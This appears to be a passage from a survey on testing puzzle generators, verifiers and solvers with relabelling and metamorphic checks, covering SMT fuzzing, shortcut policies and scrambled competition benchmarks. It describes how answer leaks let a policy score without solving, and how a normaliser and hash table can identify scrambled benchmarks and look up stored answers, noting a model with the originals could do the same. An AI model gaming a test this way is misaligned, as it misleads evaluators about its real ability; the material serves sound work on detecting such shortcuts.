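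*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) instead compares each verifier with a stricter one. Of 60 wrong answers, the open-source checker math-verify accepted 10, all in replies that mentioned the right value in passing without marking it as the final answer. A stricter checker rejected all 60 and still accepted all 40 right answers, although it could read fewer of the 100 replies (76, against 90 for math-verify). This method can find faults that comparing a verifier with itself misses, but it needs a second verifier, and someone has to decide which of the two has the right rule. If the task never asked for a marked final answer, there would be little reason to call the ten acceptances errors.

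### The generator

A generator can leak the answer through a label or a position. No single instance shows this, so the check compares two tallies over many instances:

```
for N different seeds:
    generate an instance and its answer a
    add the place of a to tally 1
    draw a random relabelling with answer map φ
    add the place of φ(a) to tally 2
report a leak if the tallies differ by more than chance
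```

The "place" can be the number of a node, the letter of a multiple-choice option or a position in a list.

A task might ask which of ten nodes in a graph is farthest from the start. If the generator builds the graph outwards, numbers the nodes from 0 as it adds them, and adds the target last, the target is always node 9. Before relabelling, a tally of 1,000 instances has all 1,000 answers at 9. After random relabelling, each number gets about 100 answers, usually between 80 and 120. The other two checks find nothing, because every stored answer is correct and the verifier judges every reply correctly. Yet on the original instances, a policy that always answers with the highest number gets full marks without using any edges. This is a shortcut, a way of getting answers accepted without solving the problem as intended.

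Detecting weaker leaks takes more instances. If the target has the highest number 15% of the time instead of the 10% expected by chance, a sample of 100 instances will contain about 5 extra cases, which could plausibly be due to chance. In 1,000 instances the excess is about 50, more than five standard deviations.

The tallies cover only the places the tester thought to count. A leak can also involve several labels at once, as in the Erdős graph data discussed in a later section, where each part of a partition was a run of consecutive numbers.

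### What random relabelling repairs

Developers can also use relabelling as a repair, by drawing a fresh random relabelling π for every instance before issuing it. If t is the target and the graph has n nodes, then for every number j

P(π(t) = j) = 1/n

The target's old number doesn't affect its new one. Always guessing the highest number now succeeds once in ten attempts, the same as any other blind guess. The developer must also shuffle the order of the edges in the text. The generator added the target last, so the target's edges may come last in the list, and renaming alone would leave that clue.

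Relabelling does not correct a solver's errors. If the program relabels an instance after solving it, a wrong length of 7 stays 7, and a wrong path becomes the same path with new labels. In general, φ maps different answers to different answers, so it can't turn a wrong answer into the right one.

Relabelling before solving puts the number 0 on a random node. Suppose the generator used to start every path at node 0, so that every stored length omitted the path's first edge. With 50 nodes and five-node paths, relabelling first would cut the share of wrong reference answers from 100% to 8%. Because the remaining errors are scattered, someone checking a handful of instances by hand could easily miss them, though they would have found the original fault immediately.

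Relabelling also doesn't fix the verifier that accepts only the stored path. Two tied paths are still tied after relabelling, and the verifier still accepts only one of them, though which correct reply it rejects may change.

### Faults found in real solvers

The best evidence that such checks find real faults comes from SMT solvers, which a generator of logic problems might well use for its reference answers. *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool called STORM. It takes an existing formula, chooses values for the variables, splits the formula into parts and records which parts are true under those values. It combines parts into larger ones with "and" and "not", tracking whether each is true, then builds a new instance from true parts and negations of false ones. The chosen values satisfy the new instance,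 so a solver that answers "unsatisfiable" is wrong.

STORM targets wrong "unsatisfiable" answers because they are harder to notice than wrong "satisfiable" ones. A solver that answers "satisfiable" usually supplies values for the variables, which anyone can check by substituting them into the formula. There is no such quick check for "unsatisfiable", and a bug-finding program that relies on a wrong "unsatisfiable" answer can accept faulty code as correct.

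Mansur and colleagues ran STORM on seven established solvers and 43 logics (combinations of theories such as integers or arrays). They found 29 previously unknown bugs of this kind in three of the solvers, 23 of them in Z3 and its variants. The developers confirmed all 29 and had fixed 19 by the time of publication. The original formulas had triggered none of them. STORM reproduced only 6 of 21 bugs that other people had reported over three months.

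Strictly speaking, STORM compares one output with an answer known in advance, not two outputs with each other. But one of its finds is a textbook violation:

¬B ∧ ¬(¬A ∧ B) ∧ A

The formula is true when A is true and B is false. Its middle part is redundant because B is already false, so the formula is equivalent to ¬B ∧ A. One of Z3's simplification procedures gave the wrong verdict on the longer version but not on the shorter one.

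*HornFuzz* (Sukhanova and Sobol, 2023) tests Spacer, a solver for constrained Horn clauses. These are rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then so does this one", and program-verification tools translate code into them. Other solvers could not be used to check Spacer's answers because their abilities differ too much, and STORM's recombined formulas would rarely have the required form.

HornFuzz takes 3,404 existing problems and applies ten kinds of change that preserve satisfiability. Some are trivial, such as swapping two conditions or replacing x < c with "x < c and x < c + 1". Others change the solver's settings. The tool checks that the verdict stays the same and substitutes the solver's solution into the changed problem to check it.

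It found two wrong verdicts and 13 cases of wrong solutions, and the developers had fixed 11 of these 15 problems by publication. One of the wrong verdicts came from just repeating a condition in a rule, changing "φ and ψ" to "φ and ψ and φ".

The experiments also show that running more tests does not necessarily produce more failure reports. In 24-hour runs, the simplest version of HornFuzz ran the solver about 146,000 times and reported 32 failures on average. The full version, which also changed solver settings and favoured problems that led the solver through rarely used steps, ran it about 47,000 times and reported 86. The failure counts include repeats because the tool can't determine whether two failures have the same cause.

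In *Metamorphic Testing for Floating-Point Performance Issues in SMT Solvers*, Abbasi and Darulova (2026) compare solvers' running times as well as their verdicts on formulas in floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic that computers use for most calculations. They collected 51 rules that simplify a formula without changing its meaning, applied at most two to each file, and ran four solvers five times on both versions. The simpler version should not take longer, but in one problem, about the scaling of a rectangle, MathSAT took 28% longer and Bitwuzla 40% longer, while Z3 was 22% faster and cvc5 7% faster.

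In the worst cases, Bitwuzla took 1.8 times as long on the simplified formula as on the original, cvc5 4.5 times, MathSAT 5.6 times and Z3 33.4 times. A slowdown is weaker evidence than a wrong verdict, because a shorter formula is not necessarily quicker to solve. Still, the comparison led to a specific cause in cvc5, where the simplification had changed one of two identical subexpressions, so the solver processed them separately instead of once. The developers confirmed this, and a later update removed the slowdown.

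A slowdown can also leave a solver without an answer. In seven cases, Z3 proved the original formula unsatisfiable but reached the 300-second time limit on the simplified one. A puzzle generator that discards instances its solver can't finish would keep the original version and drop the simplified one.

The results depended heavily on the source instances. On formulas from real Java programs and variants of them, simplification caused slowdowns in about half the files. Abbasi and Darulova learned almost nothing from formulas generated at random from a grammar. They produced 16,877 to which at least one rule applied, but these took an average of only 0.05 seconds to solve, and they kept only the 72 slowest. Developers who test a reference solver only on small, easy puzzles may learn just as little.

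### How many relations are enough

The study of student-written relations by Liu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many relations a tester needs. Its scale runs from 0, for finding only the faults that crash a program, to 1, for finding as many as a true oracle:

(faults found with relations − faults found by crashes) / (faults found with oracle − faults found by crashes)

The students wrote 99 valid relations for the five programs, between 16 and 27 for each. On average, three to six randomly picked relations were enough to reach 0.9. Individual relations varied widely, with 19 reaching 0.9 on their own and 14 staying below 0.1.

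Four assessors with experience of metamorphic testing each sorted the relations into groups by similarity. Liu and colleagues then compared sets of relations from different groups with random sets of the same size. In 14 of the 20 combinations of assessor and program, the varied sets found significantly more faults and gave steadier results. This suggests that, for a shortest-path solver, one relabelling, one change of weights and one split edge will probably find more faults than three kinds of relabelling.

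Most of the faults in this study were artificial. *Metamorphic Coverage* (2025) finds the same limitation in other work on what makes a relation effective, nearly all of which used small programs with planted faults. But the students' relations also exposed three real faults in the published programs before the experiment began. One was in a matrix multiplication program, which set `ic[0]`, instead of `ic[1]`, to 1. Of the 22 relations for that program, 17 revealed the mistake.

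## Which errors a consistency check can detect

Relabelling exposed the constructed solver in the previous section because its error depended on where the number 0 fell. If the solver had added 7 to every length, no relabelling would have exposed it, because the source and follow-up answers would have been wrong by the same amount. Khanbayov and Kurban give a rule for predicting which errors of this kind a set of transformations will miss.

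### When an error commutes with the answer map

As before, a is the correct answer to the source instance, and φ(a) is the correct answer to the follow-up. Suppose a program has a systematic error e, which means that it always returns e(a) where the correct answer is a. It then returns e(a) for the source and e(φ(a)) for the follow-up. The check applies φ to the source output and compares the result with the follow-up output, so the error goes unnoticed exactly when

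e(φ(a)) = φ(e(a))

e and φ commute, meaning that applying them in either order gives the same result. For example, suppose a solver doubles every length, so it returns 16 for the graph whose shortest path has length 8. If the tester triples the weights, the solver returns 48, which is three times 16, so the check passes. If the tester instead adds 10 to the edges at D, the correct length is 18, but the solver returns 36. The check requires 16 + 10 = 26, so it reports a violation.

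A suite of several transformations misses an error only if the error commutes with every answer map in the suite. Adding a transformation can therefore shrink the set of missed errors but never enlarge it.

For an invariance, φ(a) = a, so both sides of the equation equal e(a) whatever e is. Pure invariance checks therefore miss every systematic error that is the same on both instances. For example, the sine program that always returns 0 passes the check sin(π − x) = sin x, and more invariance checks would not expose the error. Invariance checks can detect an error that differs between the two instances, like the one that depended on the number 0.

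Chaining transformations can also hide errors. Tripling the weights and then adding 10 to the edges at D changes the correct length from 8 to 34. A solver that returns 2a + 5, where a is the correct length, gives 21 and 73, and passes because 3 × 21 + 10 = 73. Checking either step separately would have caught the error. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that separate edits always detect at least as much as the same edits combined into one, so combining them saves runs but may miss more errors.

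### Scaling and shifting

Many errors in numerical answers have the form e(a) = αa + β. A wrong unit changes α, and a misread starting point on an axis changes β. A correct program has α = 1 and β = 0. If the tester multiplies the correct answer by c, the mismatch is

e(ca) − c·e(a) = (αca + β) − (cαa + cβ) = β(1 − c)

If the tester adds δ, it is

e(a + δ) − (e(a) + δ) = δ(α − 1)

The scaling check with c ≠ 1 passes only if β = 0, and it misses a program that doubles every answer. The shifting check with δ ≠ 0 passes only if α = 1, and it misses a program that always adds 7. Only the identity, e(a) = a, passes both, so one scaling and one shift together detect every error of this form. A single source instance is enough because neither mismatch depends on a.

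The guarantee holds only for exact comparisons. Khanbayov and Kurban allow numerical answers to differ by 5%. Suppose the correct value is 100 and a model reads every value 2 too high. It reads 102, and when the correct value is tripled to 300, it reads 302. A consistent answer would be three times 102, or 306. The difference is 1.3%, so the model passes the check.

### Confused labels

The answer to some questions is a name, such as the label of the tallest of six bars. A model may consistently confuse the labels, for instance by reading A as B and B as A. Six labels have 720 permutations, including the identity, which leaves every label correct.

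Suppose the tester swaps the labels A and B on the chart. The check misses a permutation exactly when the permutation swaps A and B or leaves both unchanged. There are 2 ways to arrange A and B and 24 ways to arrange the other four labels, so the check misses 48 permutations. One of these confuses A with B. If the correct answer is A, the model outputs B. After the swap, the correct answer is B and the model outputs A, as the answer map requires.

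The tester can instead move all six labels one step round a cycle, so that A becomes B, B becomes C, and so on, with F becoming A. If an error commutes with this cycle, its effect on A determines its effect on every other label. For example, if it turns A into C, it must turn B into D and C into E. There are six choices for A, so the cycle leaves only 6 permutations undetected, again including the identity. It catches the confusion of A with B, because the model outputs B for the source and A for the follow-up, when a consistent follow-up answer would be C. The cycle leaves fewer permutations undetected than a single swap when there are at least five labels, the same number when there are four, and more when there are three.

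The paper's abstract states that no suite of swaps can catch every permutation, but the proof covers only swaps of one fixed pair. If one follow-up swaps A with B and another swaps B with C, an error can go undetected only if it leaves A, B and C unchanged. Adding swaps of C with D and D with E catches every permutation except the identity, as does combining the cycle with one swap of neighbouring labels.

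All these counts assume that the tester tries source instances that cover every possible correct answer. For example, on a chart whose correct answer is D, a model that confuses only A with B passes both the swap and the cycle.

Khanbayov and Kurban compared the two edits on 150 charts with six labels each, using vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The swap detected errors on 8 charts (5.3%) and the cycle on 66 (44.0%), including 6 of those 8. The experiment supports the prediction that cycles detect more errors than swaps, though the theory does not predict a factor of eight. The researchers write that this factor matches the ratio of 48 to 6, but those numbers count the errors each edit misses, while the percentages measure the errors it detects. If all 719 wrong permutations were equally common and the charts covered every answer, the swap would detect 93% of them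 and the cycle 99%.

### Where the assumptions fail

The theory assumes that the model makes the same error e on both instances and that the edit doesn't change how difficult the question is. A larger test by Khanbayov and Kurban shows that both assumptions sometimes fail. They kept the 97 of 900 charts on which Qwen2.5-VL-7B was wrong but gave largely the same answer when they redrew the chart in other styles. They then applied whichever edits suited each question.

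| Edit | Errors detected |
|---|---|
| Multiply the values | 57 of 64 |
| Add a constant to the values | 48 of 64 |
| Delete the tallest bar | 4 of 24 |
| Swap two labels | 2 of 31 |
| Change the axis range | 13 of 97 |

Changing the axis range does not change the correct answer, so a model that makes the same error on both figures should give the same wrong answer to both, and the check should not detect it. In 13 cases the two answers did not match, so the model's error differed between the two figures.

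Difficulty matters most for adding a constant, one of the two edits that together are supposed to catch every error of the form αa + β. As an earlier section noted, this edit made the charts easier, so a model may fail on the source and then answer the follow-up correctly. The resulting violation proves that the model made an error, but it isn't evidence that the error had this form. Khanbayov and Kurban labelled 200 wrong answers by hand and sorted all of them into numerical errors of this form (151) and confused labels (49). This is weak evidence that the numerical errors had this form, because any single wrong number equals the right one plus some constant.

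The theory also doesn't cover models whose answers to the same question vary between runs. The researchers avoided this variation in their main tests by always taking the most probable output, and they only conjecture that the theory extends to varying answers.

Even where the assumptions hold, no transformation is best for every model. A transformation detects the errors that do not commute with its answer map, so the share it detects depends on which errors the model makes. Swapping labels detected 6.5% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's consistent errors but 52.5% of InternVL2-8B's.

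### Consistent but wrong answers

Language models often repeat the same wrong answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's most probable reply is wrong and 15 randomly sampled replies all agree with it. They counted such errors on science and trivia questions for open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

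They also tested a detector that treats disagreement between samples as a sign of error. They scored it by how often it ranks a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so guessing would give 0.5. Across four models and two question sets, it scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied across samples and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors.

These experiments repeated each question word for word, so rewording the questions might have exposed some of the errors. Comparing the answers with a different model's might expose more. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Comparing the answers with reference answers exposes these errors directly, and Zhou and colleagues kept reference answers for this purpose in their logic tests. A later section gives the rate of consistent errors in those tests.

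### Shortcuts that survive relabelling

A shortcut can pass every relabelling test without being wrong in any fixed way. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) explain in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* that large random Boolean formulas with three literals per clause are almost always satisfiable when they have well below 4.26 clauses per variable, and almost always unsatisfiable when they have well above that. A policy can therefore count the clauses and variables, answer "satisfiable" whenever the ratio is below 4.26, and be right about most random formulas without looking at any of the literals.

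Renaming variables, reordering clauses and flipping all the literals of a variable leave the numbers of variables and clauses unchanged, so the policy gives the same answer before and after, whether right or wrong. New random formulas also fail to reveal the policy unless their ratio is close to the threshold. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) describes a similar narrow band for logic problems written as English sentences, in which between 35% and 65% of problems are satisfiable, and recommends testing only on problems from that band.

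A neural network can satisfy all these invariances exactly and still make many errors. Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, built a network that treats a formula as a graph of clauses and literals, so renaming, reordering and flipping can't change its answer. It was right on 85% of test formulas with 40 variables, and a relabelling test would have detected none of the errors in the other 15%.

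Developers can't simply remove such clues from their generators. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, an early language model, on problems in which it had to decide whether a statement follows from a set of facts and if-then rules. Adding a rule cannot make a provable statement unprovable, so problems with more rules are more likely to have the answer "yes". In their training data, the statement was provable in about half of the problems with 38 rules and in 93% of those with 80.

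The model relied partly on the number of rules. Balancing the test set so that this number no longer correlated with the answer (up to 80 rules) lowered accuracy on the hardest problems from 95.5% to 88.3%. Balancing the training data as well helped the model on problems from a different generator, where accuracy on the hardest rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. But the number of facts and the average length of the rules are also clues. For one typical combination of values, balancing the number of facts alone would have required generating 5.5 times as many problems, and balancing all three clues at least 55.6 times as many. Random relabelling removes clues in names and positions, but not these three.

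### Edits that flip the answer

A small edit that changes the correct answer can expose errors that relabelling misses. In a formula with three variables, x, y and z, a clause containing all three excludes exactly one of the eight possible assignments. For example, (x ∨ y ∨ z) is false only when all three variables are false. Seven different such clauses leave one assignment that works, so the formula is satisfiable. Adding the eighth makes it unsatisfiable. The ratio of clauses to variables rises only from 2.33 to 2.67, so the counting policy returns "satisfiable" both times, which is wrong for the second formula.

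A policy with its threshold at 2.5 would still get both right. To rule this out, the tester can negate one literal in one clause of the eight-clause formula. That clause now duplicates another, so no clause excludes the assignment it used to exclude, and the formula is satisfiable again. Both versions have eight clauses and three variables, so any policy that uses only these two counts must give them the same answer and get one wrong.

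Selsam and colleagues used the same idea to generate training data. Their program adds random clauses until the formula becomes unsatisfiable. Every assignment that satisfies the earlier clauses then makes every literal in the last clause false, so negating any one of those literals makes the formula satisfiable. The unsatisfiable and satisfiable formulas form a pair that differs in one literal out of about a thousand.

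Zhang, Chen and Chen test language models on similar pairs and count a pair only if the model gets both formulas right. A model that always answers "satisfiable" therefore gets 50% of the formulas right but none of the pairs. With 25 variables, GPT-5 got 79% of the pairs right. Models without special training for reasoning typically scored below 20%, worse than the 25% expected from guessing each formula at random, because most of them favoured "satisfiable".

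To use these edits, the tester must know that the answer flips, either from the construction or from a solver. A weaker relation, that adding a clause can't make an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable, can be tested without either. But the counting policy satisfies that relation too, because an extra clause only moves it towards "unsatisfiable". Requiring the two answers to differ isn't enough either, since a policy that always gives the opposite of the right answer would pass. With only two possible answers, this reversal commutes with every answer map, so only comparison with a reference answer can detect it.

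The edit should also resemble the changes the model may have learned to ignore. In *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, Dong and Qin (2026) trained networks to find a graph's minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the smallest total length that connects all the nodes. Attaching new nodes through a single edge never changes which original edges belong to the tree, but attaching them through two edges can. If an edge A–B of length 5 is in the tree and a new node E joins A at length 1 and B at length 2, both new edges are shorter than A–B and replace it in the tree. A network that ignores everything attached to the graph would pass every single-edge test but fail this one.

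Training one of the networks to ignore single-edge attachments partly had this effect. On small graphs, the share of attachments that wrongly changed its answer fell from 2.91% to between 0.52% and 2.02%, depending on the training method, with almost no change in accuracy. But the network's response rate to two-edge attachments that did change the correct answer also fell, from 97.6% to between 66.0% and 79.0%. When Dong and Qin instead changed the correct answer by shortening an existing edge, the network still responded about 99.5% of the time, so a tester who used only that edit would have seen no loss.

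Similar tests exist outside graphs and formulas. *VisualFLIP* (2026) makes small changes to images, such as altering the number of tiger faces in a scene, so that the answer to a fixed question changes. A model that repeats its old answer has not used the part of the image that changed. *ReverseMath* (2026) alters mathematics problems so that they ask for a different quantity. Many models failed on altered problems even though they could still solve the original problems after a purely symbolic rewrite.

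### Tracking a substitution

Relabelling is a stronger test when the correct answer must change with the labels. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test whether a model answers from the passages it receives or from memory. A program replaces the names of people, places and organisations in a question and its passages with invented names of the same type, and shifts the dates. Each original name gets its own replacement, so the program can translate the model's new answer back and compare it with the old one.

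Suppose a question asks who runs a company, and the passages mention the company but not its head. A model that remembers the name may give it both before and after a paraphrase, so the paraphrase test doesn't detect that the model is relying on memory. If the program replaces the company's name with an invented one, the model may fail to recall the head and answer that there is no information. The check then reports a violation because the two answers disagree. If the model still guesses the company from other details and gives the remembered name, the check passes, because that name appears in neither the question nor the passages and the translation leaves it unchanged. If the passages do name the head, the substitution changes that name too, so the correct answer changes. A model that always gives the same name then fails the check, though it passes the paraphrase test, because a constant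 answer commutes with the identity but not with such a substitution.

Nguyen and colleagues compared several kinds of rewrite on questions whose passages either supported an answer or only mentioned the relevant names. For GPT-5.1, the new answer agreed with the old one, after translation where needed, at these rates:

| Rewrite | Passages support the answer | Passages do not |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 81.1% | 80.0% |
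| Other real names | 68.7% | 47.5% |
| Invented names | 80.4% | 21.5% |

Agreement after substitution is much better evidence that the passages support the answer than agreement after a paraphrase, which provides almost none. Invented names are especially useful substitutes because the model can't associate them with anything it has memorized.

Twin Worlds also found unsupported answers that repeated sampling missed. On 200 unanswerable questions, the model declined to answer 71% of the time with Twin Worlds and 9% with a method that checks whether repeated samples agree. This comparison favours Twin Worlds because the researchers had picked questions on which the samples agreed. Removing the translation step, which is a fairer measure of its effect, lowered GPT-5.1's combined score for correct answers and appropriate refusals from 0.971 to 0.904.

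Substitution doesn't always change the answer. One of the questions is about the occupation of the Canadian politician Matthew McKay, whom the passage describes as a dentist. Replacing his name leaves the answer "dentist" unchanged, so this is again an invariance check. It can still detect a model that relies on the familiar name to produce its answer, but it would miss one that answers "dentist" whatever the passage contains.

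## Scrambled benchmarks in solver competitions

Organisers of solver competitions have renamed and shuffled logic problems since at least 2002. Their experience shows how easily someone with the original problems can undo these changes, and how much the changes affect solvers that don't cheat.

### Public problems with stored answers

SAT solvers are programs that decide whether a Boolean formula is satisfiable. At the 2002 SAT solver competition, the organisers renamed the literals in newly submitted formulas, reordered the clauses and deleted the comments (Simon, Le Berre and Hirsch, *The SAT2002 Competition*, 2002). CASC, a competition for programs that prove theorems, uses a similar procedure to keep any system from gaining or losing because of how a problem is written (CASC, *The CADE ATP System Competition*).

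The SMT competition takes its problems, called benchmarks, from a public library. *The SMT Competition 2015–2018* (Weber, Conchon and colleagues, 2019) reports that the library grew from 1,352 benchmarks in 2005 to 347,011 in 2018. Anyone can contribute, including people who enter solvers, so the organisers publish all eligible benchmarks in advance to keep the contest fair. Until 2015 they used only benchmarks with a known answer, which the library stores with the benchmark. An entrant could submit a "solver" that looks up these answers in a table, which would do very well in the competition but be useless on any new problem. The rules forbid this, and scrambling was meant to make it harder.

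The version of the competition's scrambler in use from 2011 had seven steps. Weber wrote a normaliser, a program that counters them one by one.

| Step | Scrambler | Normaliser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delete comments, extra brackets and other text with no logical effect | The same |
| 2 | Rename all symbols x1, x2, … in order of appearance | The same for an original; keep the names in a scrambled copy |
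| 3 | Shuffle variables that share a quantifier | Sort them |
| 4 | Shuffle the arguments of operators such as + and "and" | Sort them |
| 5 | Turn about half the comparisons around | Make all comparisons point the same way |
| 6 | Shuffle consecutive declarations | Sort them |
| 7 | Shuffle consecutive assertions | Sort them |

### Sorting what the scrambler shuffled

The scrambler makes its random choices from a seed that the organisers fix only after the deadline for entries. An entrant can't know in advance what the scrambled text will look like, but Weber's attack doesn't require the seed. Take a benchmark with two assertions:

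```
p < q
q + r < 9
```

Step 2 renames p, q and r to x1, x2 and x3. After the other steps, the scrambled copy might be:

```
9 > x3 + x2
x1 < x2
```

The normaliser turns the first comparison around, sorts the terms in the sum and then sorts the two lines. This gives x1 < x2 and x2 + x3 < 9, the same output as for the original. The result is a normal form, a standard way of writing an instance, chosen so that equivalent versions come out identical.

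Weber normalised all 154,238 benchmarks from the main track of the 2015 competition, computed a SHA-512 hash of each normal form, and stored the hashes in a table with the answers. An entrant could have built this table before the competition. During the contest, the program would only have to normalise each scrambled benchmark, compute its hash and look up the answer. Two originals that share a normal form have the same answer, so the lookup would still be correct.

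On the competition's own machines, the lookup program answered every benchmark correctly and never took longer than 37 seconds. Weber compared it with an imaginary solver that matches the best real entrant on each benchmark. The lookup program took 7,729 seconds in total and the imaginary solver took 1,721,874, about 223 times as long. About two thirds of the imaginary solver's total comes from the 482 benchmarks that no entrant solved in time, each counted at the limit of 2,400 seconds. The real solvers were faster than the lookup program on some benchmarks, mostly very easy ones.

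Weber had no reason to believe that anyone had cheated this way. Winners gain little besides recognition, and most of the solvers are open source, so other people can inspect them.

The lookup program would also pass every invariance check built from the scrambler's seven steps, because it gives the same correct answer to all scrambled versions of a library benchmark. It has no method for solving any of them, but only benchmarks from outside the library would reveal this. Testers who rename the problems in a public test set for language models run the same risk. If the new names follow a predictable order, a developer who has the originals can match them to the rewritten problems, and so can a model that has the originals and can run code.

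Normal forms also have legitimate uses, such as finding duplicate benchmarks. Of the library's 196,375 benchmarks with a single question, 21,084 were exact copies of others. Comparing normal forms raised the number of duplicates to 30,799, or 16% of the benchmarks, and one benchmark had 1,499 versions. The comparison also provided answers for 119 benchmarks that had no known answer, because each shared a normal form with a benchmark that did. The count probably misses some duplicates, because changing the order of a benchmark's lines can change its normal form. For instance, swapping the two lines in the example above would rename q to x1 instead of x2.

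The developer of a puzzle generator can use the same method to keep renamed copies of training problems out of a test set. Comparing the texts alone would have missed almost a third of the duplicates in the SMT library.

### A random permutation of the names

The attack works because the scrambler assigns names in the order of the original text before it shuffles anything, so the names in the scrambled copy still reveal that order. Weber's repair adds a step that randomly permutes the names. In the example, x1, x2 and x3 might become x3, x1 and x2, which turns the assertions into x3 < x1 and x1 + x2 < 9. Sorting these lines doesn't bring back x1 < x2 and x2 + x3 < 9. Trying every renaming would be impractical, because 20 names already allow about 2.4 quintillion.

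There are better ways to recognise a scrambled copy of a benchmark than trying every possible scrambling, so Weber compared the task with graph isomorphism, a well-studied problem. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the nodes of one turns it into the other. A graph can be turned into a benchmark by making each node a true-or-false variable and each edge an assertion that its two variables are equal. For example, the edges A–B and B–C become A = B and B = C. Two graphs are isomorphic exactly when their benchmarks are scrambled copies of each other, so a fast way to recognise scrambled copies would also be a fast way to recognise isomorphic graphs.

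The reverse also holds. A graph can represent any benchmark, using one node for each name, a tree for each assertion, and an edge from each occurrence of a name to that name's node. A fast test for graph isomorphism would then recognise scrambled copies, so recognising them is as hard as graph isomorphism. When Weber wrote, nobody had found an algorithm for graph isomorphism that was provably fast on all graphs.

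This applies to the hardest cases. In the example, q is the only name that occurs in both lines, so it is easy to identify even after the scrambler renames it. Weber acknowledges that many existing benchmarks, perhaps all, may be easy enough to recognise in practice.

The extra step made scrambling the whole library 28% slower. For the 2016 competition, the organisers adopted a new algorithm that makes the original benchmark harder to identify, as Conchon, Déharbe and colleagues (2016) announced in *11th International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition*.

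Under the current rules, *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026), the competition still scrambles its benchmarks, but only "slightly". Identifying a benchmark by features of its text still counts as cheating. The seed combines numbers submitted by the entrants with the opening value of a New York Stock Exchange index, so the organisers cannot choose one that favours a particular solver.

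Other rules make a table of answers less useful. In one track, solvers must supply values for the variables, which a separate program checks. In another, they must name a set of assertions that contradict each other, which other solvers check. Benchmarks without a known answer have also counted in the main track since 2017, as Weber and colleagues report, and a table would have no answers for those. But solvers in the main track, now called the Single Query Track, still have to give only a verdict, so a lookup program that recognised the scrambled benchmarks could do well there.

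### How scrambling affects honest solvers

Scrambling caused a different problem in SAT competitions. Le Berre and Simon (2005), in *Fifty-Five Solvers in Vancouver*, recall that some entrants in 2003 found their solvers did much better on the original industrial formulas than on the shuffled versions used in the competition. The organisers therefore ran each industrial formula in 2004 both unshuffled and in two shuffled versions. The solvers did worse on the shuffled versions, and later competitions dropped the shuffling.

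Biere and Heule suggest an explanation. A SAT solver searches by picking a variable, trying a value for it and working out the consequences. Many solvers first pick variables in the order of their numbering in the formula. That order often reflects the structure of the original problem, such as a circuit. The first picks therefore tend to be good ones, and shuffling removes this advantage.

To find out how much this still mattered, they built a scrambler with adjustable strength. It gives the item at position i, out of n variables or clauses, the new value

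i + w · n · d

where d is a random number between 0 and 1, and then sorts the items by these values. With 1,000 clauses and w = 0.01, no clause can change places with one that is ten or more positions away. They ran seven leading solvers from the 2017 competition on 849 formulas, each in its original form and 19 scrambled forms, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per run. The 118,860 runs took more than 12 years of processor time.

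These are the results for the 350 formulas of the 2017 competition. The averages cover all 20 forms, including the original.

| Solver | Solved, original | Solved, average | Rank, original | Rank, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapleLCM | 208 | 203.85 | 1 | 1.00 |
| MapleCOMSPS | 184 | 182.95 | 2 | 2.40 |
| COMiniSatPS Pulsar | 181 | 180.90 | 3 | 2.75 |
| CaDiCaL | 180 | 175.15 | 4 | 4.40 |
| tch_glucose3 | 172 | 172.00 | 5 | 5.35 |
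| Glucose 4.1 | 171 | 172.10 | 6 | 5.10 |
| glu_vc | 165 | 159.95 | 7 | 7.00 |

The first-place and last-place solvers never changed, and those in between mostly swapped places with close neighbours. Biere and Heule had expected substantial effects on individual solvers, but were surprised that the ranking was so stable. A solver's total can also hide changes, because each formula it newly solves cancels out one it no longer solves.

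Moving clauses within a window of 10% let Glucose 4.1 solve ten more formulas, and Biere and Heule note that many papers present a gain of ten as proof that a new technique works. They recommend also running the solver without the technique on several scrambled versions, to see whether the technique always does better. The same precaution makes sense when a new training method lets a language model solve a few more problems on a single version of a test set.

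The ranking was less stable on 299 application formulas from the 2016 competition. CaDiCaL won on the originals with 154 solved to MapleLCM's 152, but after scrambling it averaged 145.80 to MapleLCM's 147.10. All seven solvers did worse on average, losing about four formulas each, compared with two on the 2017 set. Biere and Heule suggest this may be because developers had tuned their solvers on the 2016 formulas, but add that the difference could be a coincidence. On 200 hand-crafted formulas from the same year, the solvers on average did slightly better across the 20 forms than on the originals, which tuning doesn't explain.

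Cheating by lookup is a smaller concern in SAT competitions, where solvers must back up each verdict with a satisfying assignment or a proof. Biere and Heule know of no attempt to cheat this way. They think developers are more likely to store good decisions for known formulas unintentionally, by tuning their solvers on those formulas.

The experiment suggests that a drop in a language model's accuracy after a problem is rewritten need not be a sign of memorisation. A SAT solver that stores no answers and follows a sound procedure can also fail on an equivalent instance because it runs out of time, though it then returns no answer rather than a wrong one. A limit on the length of a model's reasoning may have a similar effect, which a later section discusses.

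### Normalising inputs to make solvers stable

People who use SMT solvers at work call this problem instability. A program-verification tool may send a solver nearly the same formulas every night, and renaming one function can turn a quick answer into a timeout. Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization*, catalogued more than 100 complaints from interviews with people who use or work on SMT solvers. Instability came up second most often, after the wish for better diagnostics when a solver fails.

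Their remedy is to normalise each formula before passing it to the solver. If all equivalent versions had the same normal form, the solver would receive the same input for each and behave the same way. In principle, a perfect normaliser could go through every reordering and renaming of a formula and keep the version that comes first in a fixed order. But they show that perfect normalisation, too, is as hard as graph isomorphism, so they use an approximation.

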